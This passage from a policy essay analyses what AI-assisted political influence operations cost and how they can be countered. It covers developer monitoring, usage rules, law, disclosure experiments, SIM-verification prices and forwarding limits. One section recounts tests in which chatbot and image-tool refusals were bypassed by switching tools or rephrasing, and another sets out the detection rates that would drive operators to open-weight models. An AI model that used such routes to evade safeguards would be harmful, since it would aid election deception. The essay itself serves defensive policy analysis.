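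Even the lowest of these rates, 0.1%, means catching the operator about 13,000 times, because ten million posts require about 13 million drafts in the example. Developers count operations rather than messages in their threat reports, so the reports don't show how close real monitoring comes to these thresholds.

The calculation so far assumes that an operator who leaves the hosted model must write by hand. In that case, ideal monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts. Musser estimates that the added cost falls to under $250,000 if an open-weight model 90% as good is available. In the worked example, switching to the weaker model raises the cost of a post from 13.1 to 14.5 cents, so monitoring can add at most about 1.5 cents a post, or $145,000 in all. A detection rate of roughly 0.2% is enough to make the operator switch.

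These sums are uncertain. Musser also gives a maximum of $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million, when an open-weight model is usable 70% of the time. This maximum is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis, because the formula gives only about $93,000 at average values if the hosted model is usable 75% of the time.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the best hosted ones, but the gap hardly matters for short posts. The small models that Olejnik tested stayed in character and never refused. Losing access to a hosted model does not hurt an operator who can get equally usable posts from an open-weight one.

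An operator is even harder to deter without a human reviewer. Ten million unreviewed posts cost about $14,000, so using a model 90% as good would add only about $1,600. The operator would have reason enough to switch to that model if it lost just one account for every 60,000 drafts.

Small operations have less reason to switch from hosted models to open-weight ones. Musser estimated that paying $600 to adapt an open-weight model was worthwhile only above about 130,000 posts, assuming a hosted model was equally good and its developer detected 0.1% of drafts. The Brexit network posted 65,000 tweets, half that number. But Olejnik's models needed no adaptation, so the threshold is probably much lower now.

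Losing access to the best model costs an influence operation more when it relies on conversation, because each listener is expensive to recruit. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, two open-weight Llama models were about three-quarters as persuasive as the commercial models. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid on Meta, that difference raises the cost per persuaded person from $74 to $98, so an operator who wanted 10,000 supporters would pay about $245,000 more. Both groups of models have improved since, and training a small model to persuade can close the gap, though collecting the training conversations would cost about £100,000. Restricting access to the best models therefore most hinders an operator who pays for every listener and cannot afford that training.

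### What developers forbid

In 2024 the leading developers banned most uses of their models for political campaigning. OpenAI said it would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) set out a similar ban. But a ban doesn't raise an operator's costs unless someone enforces it. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation generated personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes using an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

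The companies have since set different limits. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still allows campaigns to use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing, but bans election interference, attempts to discourage voting and deception about where AI-generated content came from. Users who break these rules can lose their accounts.

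Anthropic dropped its blanket limit after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It now prohibits uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that target voters. A candidate who generates a hundred versions of a leaflet, none aimed at a particular group, may therefore break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, used to include persuasion among the capabilities it tracked, and a high enough rating could have blocked a model's release. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from that list and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. This moved the restriction from a model's release to its use, shortly before the large experiments of 2025 and 2026 showed how persuasive models had become.

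### What the law requires

The European Union takes a different view of the same risk. Its voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires signatories, including OpenAI, to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that argues using selected facts would probably be legal under the Act. Even if it made false claims, a prosecutor would struggle to show that one conversation caused significant harm.

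The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. From the same date, anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

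Rules elsewhere are weaker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Where binding rules exist, companies don't always follow them. Brazilian electoral law forbids chatbots from recommending candidates, but the campaign group Ekō found that four major chatbots had done so before the country's 2026 elections, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). Laws are also far easier to enforce against companies and registered campaigns than against a troll farm in another country.

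### Tests before the midterms

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots' election safeguards between February and August 2026. Researchers posing as believers in election conspiracies put false claims to six chatbots, and all six rejected the claims even when pressed (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The chatbots did not readily spread the falsehoods themselves, but this is weak evidence about whether they would help a propagandist.

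In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden described a second test that came closer to that question. Researchers asked chatbots how to make fake evidence of election fraud convincing, and all of them helped. Most then refused to write a hundred prompts for generating such fakes in bulk, but Grok wrote them. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers then tried produced some deceptive material.

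Refusals were easy to get around by switching tools. The image generator Runway replaced ballots with ordinary mail in a scene of ballot tampering, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back when asked. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version removed the mark. An operator therefore needs only one permissive tool, which does not have to be open-weight.

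Safeguards can improve quickly when a company decides to act. By October, ChatGPT was answering requests for fake election images with cartoons or refusals. But *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found no real improvement in the other five image generators it retested. Meta's tool produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

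Anthropic reports much better results for text in its own tests. It gave two Claude models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. The legitimate requests included creating campaign content. An influence operation can ask for the same content and later publish it under a false name.

### Time and evidence

Restrictions can still be useful even if a determined operator could avoid them, because many operators are not determined. Musser suggests that propagandists may settle for whatever tool is convenient, and that a refusal or a quick account closure may discourage some of them from using models at all. Olejnik argues, sensibly, that a covert operation cannot safely rely on a company that can watch it and shut it down. But Russian and Iranian operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, two years after OpenAI began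 exposing such accounts.

Careless operators give investigators evidence they could not easily get elsewhere. OpenAI learned about the size of the Chinese "cyber special operations" because a user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. If strict monitoring had already driven that user to an open-weight model, nobody outside the operation might have seen those reports. Monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even when it adds almost nothing to an operator's costs, and the evidence may justify waiting a while before closing an account.

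Delay has some value too, as Howard said of GPT-2, and a lead of a few months over open-weight models can last through an election campaign. But holding back a model also delays its use by teachers, programmers and everyone else. That would be a large loss to accept in order to deny a slightly better writing tool to propagandists who can already produce good text.

Restrictions impose a much smaller burden if they cover only deception. When a developer forbids networks of fake voters, it denies covert operators the main thing they want from the model without taking anything from a party that signs its messages.

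### Who else pays

Broad bans on AI models mostly restrict the people who obey them. A school board candidate with no staff who wants a model to write a different letter for each neighbourhood would lose that help, while a national campaign could hire a contractor or run an open-weight model itself. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Making campaigns answer for what their chatbots say would address that danger more directly than keeping small campaigns away from the tools.

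Monitoring also flags honest users by mistake, and because they vastly outnumber propagandists, even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose a million people use a model for political writing and 100 of them run influence operations. A detector that catches 90% of the operators and wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand would flag 90 operators and about 1,000 honest users. Automatically closing every flagged account would cut off about eleven honest users for each propagandist. Human investigators could correct most of these errors, but they would have to read users' political writing to do so.

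Restricting access also raises the question of who makes the rules. In 2023 OpenAI objected to how a firm was marketing ChatGPT for political use, the first known case of the company policing how others advertised its technology, according to Futurism. A private company may reasonably choose its customers. But when a few companies supply the tools that many people write with, their terms of service start to work like election law, even though nobody voted for them and users can't appeal to a court. The companies also have their own interests in what those rules cover. For example, OpenAI's ban on mass messaging covers ballot measures, which would include a local vote on a data centre.

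### Money, speech and *Buckley v. Valeo*

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about the cost of political speech in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It struck down limits on campaign spending, including a $1,000 cap on what a person could spend independently to support or oppose a candidate. The Court reasoned that nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money, so limiting spending limits how much people can say and how many can hear them. It compared such limits to letting people drive as far as they like on a single tank of petrol.

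The same reasoning seems to apply to a tool that makes speech cheaper. At the prices worked out earlier, $1,000 pays for about 2,300 posts written by hand, 7,700 that a model drafts and a person reviews, or 700,000 that a model writes and nobody reviews. Forbidding the tool therefore reduces how much a speaker can produce, just as a smaller budget would. The Court also rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. That makes it hard to defend an American law restricting access to AI models on the ground that one side has better AI.

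The analogy fails in several ways. *Buckley* limits what the government may do and does not stop a developer from setting its own terms. A ban on one tool is also narrower than a cap on total spending, which affects every method of communication, because the speaker can still write by hand or buy as many advertisements as they like. The case offers little protection to foreign governments, which run many of the operations in question, because American law bans foreign nationals from spending money on American elections.

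Deception also matters. The Court upheld the requirement that campaigns disclose their donors, partly because voters have an interest in knowing where the money comes from. American law protects anonymous pamphlets, so writers don't lose protection just by hiding their names. But someone who invents 5,000 supporters, unlike a single anonymous author, misleads readers about how many people agree.

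The Court was also thinking of money that buys an audience. Being able to produce text for free doesn't bring it readers, as the Meta trial and the Russian tweets showed. A ban on AI writing would therefore silence honest speakers less than a spending cap would, but it would also do less to stop propaganda for the same reason.

Other democracies would not start from *Buckley*. Britain caps campaign spending and bans political advertising on television, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld the television ban. Even there, a restriction has to be proportionate to its aim, so courts ask whether a milder one would work.

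### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Requiring disclosure is milder than restricting access, but the kind of disclosure the AI Act requires seems to do little. In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. All of them knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group received no further information. A second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue, the method it would use and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

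Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, by 13.1 points with one, and by 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI; at least 98% of each group recognised this. The instructions did not drive people away, and those who could read them wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. But every participant had to complete at least two rounds, so the experiment could not show how many would have ignored such a chatbot in real life.

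Halving the persuasive effect doubles the cost per persuaded person. At Chen and colleagues' prices, recruiting a supporter on Meta would cost $147 instead of $74. Monitoring can add far less, about a cent per post, when a good open-weight model is available.

Some of the effect may come from the chatbot's instructions to hide its purpose, which give people good reason to distrust it. Disclosure might hurt a campaign less if it gave no such instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure only as a whole, so they cannot tell how much of the effect came from this part. They also chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade, and they note that the effect may fade as users get used to such notices. Participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose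 their instructions.

The greater difficulty is that covert operators will not disclose anything, but a general warning doesn't need their cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were warned that models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the model would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

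Measured in points rather than percentages, the pooled reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the effect of the general warning on its own fell just short of statistical significance, so the combined result is more convincing than either study alone. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether a warning would also make people resist accurate arguments, such as those from a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories.

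A warning like this could appear in a hosted chatbot or a school lesson. It would help least against the influence operations that inspired the argument about cost, because someone reading a post from a fake neighbour doesn't know that a model wrote it. Disclosure is therefore a good substitute for restricting lawful campaign chatbots, which can be made to comply, but a poor substitute for restrictions meant to stop fake personas.

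### When a restriction would be proportionate

The easiest restriction to justify is a rule against using a model to impersonate voters or hide who is behind a campaign. It targets the deception that makes an operation covert and leaves people free to argue for whatever they like. Before closing an account, the developer should have evidence of deception, such as one user controlling several invented identities. Political content or a large number of messages would not be enough. Even an accurate detector would flag many honest users, so a person should check each case and the user should be able to appeal.

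OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messaging is harder to defend as protection against influence operations. It applies to candidates who sign their own names, and a covert operator can generate the same text on an open-weight model. The company can keep the rule for other reasons, such as not wanting its product used to flood voters with messages. A government that imposed the rule on every developer would need evidence that signed messages do serious harm and that disclosure could not prevent that harm.

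Withholding data or a model is easier to justify when it is specialised and scarce. The UK AI Security Institute decided not to share most of its persuasion transcripts, which does little harm to ordinary campaigners but means that an operator who wants similar data has to pay to collect it. Withholding a model trained specifically to change political opinions could be justified in the same way. Withholding a general-purpose model for the same reason would burden millions of people who have no interest in politics.

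Any such restriction should also have a review date. If an open-weight model with the same persuasive ability appears, an operator can switch to it within days, and the restriction will then mostly burden people who follow the rules.

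## Raising the price of fake accounts and mass forwarding

Social media companies can make an influence operation more expensive whether people or AI write its messages. They control much of the cost of delivering messages, which is the cost AI lowers least, and they can make it harder for operators to open accounts and for users to forward messages.

Most operations need many accounts. Forty fake comments look like the views of forty residents only if they appear under forty names. Platforms tend to notice an account that posts hundreds of times an hour. An operator with a single account also loses everything when the platform closes it. Operators also use spare accounts to like and share their own posts, which makes the posts look popular.

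To limit fake accounts, most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. A program can create any number of email addresses for almost nothing, but getting a phone number usually means buying a SIM card.

### The price of a phone check

Vendors now get around this check by keeping racks of SIM cards, receiving the codes, and selling each one to whoever is opening the account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these codes for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a program collects prices from several large vendors and averages them, giving more weight to codes in plentiful supply.

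The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code | Codes for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

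The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. Codes can be cheap elsewhere because a vendor can use one card on hundreds of platforms. In October 2025, European police seized 40,000 active SIM cards from a service that fraudsters had used to open almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. That is about 1,250 accounts per card, though the service had probably used other cards before the raid.

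A cheap verification code doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 26-cent code that works 21% of the time costs $1.24 per working account.

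In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code also rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local needs local numbers. A Facebook account opened with a Russian number can post about an American election without most users noticing where the number is from.

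The researchers think influence operations probably caused the increases. But fraudsters and lawful campaigners may also want more phone numbers at election time, and nobody can tell from prices who is buying. The increases are too small to deter many people. At WhatsApp's global average of $1.02 per code, a 15% increase adds about $1,500 to the cost of 10,000 accounts.

### Whom a higher price would stop

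Almost anyone planning a campaign with 10,000 accounts could afford $1,000, but a price of $49,300 would stop most people working alone and many small political groups. The Internet Research Agency's American unit could have paid it, since the unit spent that much every two and a half weeks.

Expensive accounts also reduce what an operator gains from AI. Writing the Brexit network's 65,000 tweets by hand would have cost about $28,600. At British prices, phone codes for its 13,000 accounts would add only $1,300. Writing would then make up 96% of the combined cost, and free text would let the operator do 23 times as much for the same money. At Japanese prices, the codes would cost about $64,000, writing's share would fall to 31%, and free text would multiply the output by only 1.4. (Including the cost of running the accounts would lower both multiples.)

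However, an operator targeting Japan on X or Facebook doesn't have to pay Japanese prices, because it can open accounts with British numbers and post in Japanese. Making SIM cards harder to buy in one country therefore protects WhatsApp and Telegram there better than it protects public platforms, where operators can use the cheapest numbers from any country. A platform could refuse numbers from countries where they are cheap, but that would shut out real users there.

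Some operations need very few accounts. The Zurich researchers on Reddit used 33, and Japanese codes for them would have cost $163. An advertiser may need only one. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), which covers an annual test by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, reports that advertisements run from fake accounts bought online received 206,234 views for €130.

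Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, said that higher prices are "likely to suppress rates of malicious online activity". That is an inference from prices, because the index doesn't measure how many operations target each country or how much harm they do. Even if Japan has fewer foreign operations than Britain, its language could be the reason.

Britain may soon provide a better test. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm, a device that runs many SIM cards at once, without a legitimate reason. The UK government said the ban would start six months later, with unlimited fines in England and Wales. The index can show whether British codes become more expensive, but researchers would need data from the platforms to find out whether fewer fake accounts target British voters, because operators can switch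 to other cheap numbers. The Jerusalem Post reports that Indonesian numbers also cost 10 cents or less.

### Closing accounts after they open

A platform can also raise an operator's costs by closing fake accounts faster. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid commercial vendors for likes, comments and followers on their own non-political posts. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that supplied this activity. Five weeks later, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of them, compared with about 13% in the 2024 test.

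If a platform removes a share *q* of accounts, an operator has to buy 1/(1 − *q*) accounts for each one that survives. The table combines the removal rates with the prices the researchers found for ready-made accounts.

| Platform | Price of an account | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | €0.01 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | €0.07 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | €0.08 |
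| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | €0.14 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | €0.15 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | €0.26 |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | €17.88 |

X removed about twenty times as large a share of its fake accounts as TikTok did, but a surviving account cost about the same on both because accounts on X were so cheap to begin with. Only VKontakte, a Russian social network, made surviving accounts expensive. Ten thousand would cost about €179,000 there, compared with about €100 on Instagram.

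Accounts on VKontakte rose in price more than on any other platform between 2024 and 2025. Phone verification probably wasn't the reason, because the cheapest phone codes for VKontakte became cheaper over the same period. VKontakte accepts new users only through its mobile app, which makes it more complicated to automate opening accounts. Other platforms could adopt the same requirement without asking users for a passport.

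The table is based on the assumption that the accounts for sale are as easy to catch as those in the test, which were used to sell likes and comments in bulk. A fake person who posts twice a day may last much longer. But when such an account is caught, the operator loses its followers and also has to pay for a replacement.

### Slowing messages down

Users of messaging apps deliver many of the messages themselves by forwarding what they receive. WhatsApp can't read the messages because it encrypts them, so its forwarding limits apply to true and false ones alike. It first tried a limit of five chats at a time in India, where people forward more than in any other country (WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding*), and extended it worldwide in 2019. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded at least five times. Since 2022, users have been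 able to send any forwarded message to only one group at a time.

WhatsApp says the 2019 limit cut forwarding by over 25%. 9to5Google (2020) reports that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% less than three weeks after the company announced the 2020 limit. Both figures come from WhatsApp's own counts, which include jokes and prayers as well as propaganda and miss text that people copy into new messages. Mozilla, a technology non-profit, complains in *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions* that outsiders can't tell from such figures whether the limits disrupt deliberate campaigns.

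Forwarding limits slow the spread of a message, but they work less well when more people want to share it. Suppose each group has 100 members, and one of them forwards the message to as many new groups as the app allows. With a limit of 20, each group passes the message to 20 more. With a limit of five, each passes it to five more, so the number of new groups still grows at each step, but more slowly. With a limit of one, that number stays the same. But if three members of each group forward the message, the number of new groups triples at each step even with a limit of one.

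Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, reached a similar conclusion with real data. They collected images from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, mapped which groups shared members, and simulated a rumour spreading through them like an infection. In the simulation, limiting forwards to five chats, rather than the 256 that early versions allowed, slowed the rumour by a factor of ten to a hundred, though a highly shareable rumour still reached nearly everyone.

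Delay can still prevent some exposures, because about 80% of the images circulated for no more than two days. A rumour that loses its appeal in that time may stop spreading before it reaches many people, and a delay of a few days would matter a great deal just before an election.

However, reducing exposure may not change beliefs. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, describes an experiment with more than 700 Brazilian WhatsApp users before the 2022 presidential election. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks and not to open such files. These users remembered seeing fewer false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, and somewhat fewer true headlines. On average, they were no better at telling that the rumours were false and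 no less polarised.

People who normally received political messages several times a day got better at spotting false rumours, but people who rarely received them got worse. The experiment changed what individuals saw while their friends kept forwarding as usual, so it can't show what would happen if a whole country forwarded less.

Evidence from public platforms is mixed. A study of two years of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo, summarised by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2022), found that false news survived for a shorter time than true news after Weibo restricted forwarding. In the United States, Twitter added a prompt in October 2020 that encouraged people to think before sharing. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) analysed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that the prompt reduced news sharing in general, with a larger drop for left-wing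 outlets than for right-wing ones. Visits to news websites also fell.

Making people aware of misinformation may work better than slowing them down. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures, including extra clicks to confirm a post, in a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 midterms. Raising awareness reduced the sharing of false news most effectively, and it increased the sharing of true news.

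### What honest users lose

Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a pause before forwarding during elections. The company refused, partly because the change would affect harmless messages even more than its existing limits do. That burden is small, since anyone can still send a message to one chat after another, but identity checks can burden people much more.

Many people buy temporary phone numbers for innocent reasons. ChinaTechNews' *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) reports that thousands of Britons use them to stay anonymous on shopping and dating sites. Some vendors are Russian or Chinese, so their customers risk giving their data to firms they have little reason to trust. Malaysiakini (2025) reports that people also use them to get around censorship.

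Strict SIM registration puts dissidents at the greatest risk. If every SIM card is linked to a passport, a government that can demand records from phone companies can find out who runs a critical account. The same government can issue as many registered SIM cards as it likes to its own propagandists. Strict registration may therefore silence an authoritarian state's critics without making the state's own propaganda more expensive.

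Registration also excludes people whose papers the state doesn't accept. Pakistan's telecoms regulator blocked more than 5.8 million mobile subscriptions in the 2025–26 financial year (Faisal, 2026, *PTA Blocked 5.8 Million SIMs and 28 Million Fake IMEIs*). About 2.9 million were registered to identity cards that had been cancelled or impounded, or whose owners had died. More than 1.5 million were registered to documents held by Afghans living in Pakistan. Some of those registrations may have been fraudulent, but a refugee who loses a phone number can lose access to work, money and family.

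India instead limits how many numbers each person can hold. Since August 2026, the limit has been nine mobile connections, or six in some regions (Kapoor (2026), in *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections*). Few honest users need a tenth phone number, but someone who wanted 10,000 Indian numbers would have to use the identities of at least 1,112 people. The rule still requires everyone to register, so it doesn't protect anonymity.

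### Proving personhood without giving a name

Supporters of "proof of personhood" reply that a platform can limit fake accounts without learning who its users are. An issuer, such as a government or a private company, checks once that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before, then gives them a digital credential. When they join a platform, their phone sends a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof includes a code that is always the same for that person on that platform but different on every other platform. The platform can therefore refuse a second account without knowing the person's name, and two platforms can't compare codes to discover that they share a user.

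An operator who wanted 10,000 accounts on one platform would then need credentials from 10,000 people. If people sold theirs for a hypothetical $5 each, the accounts would cost $50,000, about the same as with Japanese phone codes. At $50 each, they would cost $500,000.

This would do little against a government that issues credentials, because the government could create false ones for its staff. Platforms would have to decide which issuers to trust, and rejecting an issuer would exclude honest people who had no other. Credentials would also not stop the Chinese civil servants who post during office hours, since they are real people. And a verified person can still publish AI-written text.

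A strict limit of one account per person would also make mistakes more serious. The Chinese teams that claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against a dissident could do more damage if the dissident could not open another account. People without documents might still fail the first check, unless the issuer accepted other evidence that they were real.

Many of these problems would be smaller if platforms asked for a credential only where the number of people matters. Anyone could post without one, but a petition or public consultation could count verified people separately. The Californian air-quality agency could then have learned how many people were behind the 20,000 emails it received without asking for their names.
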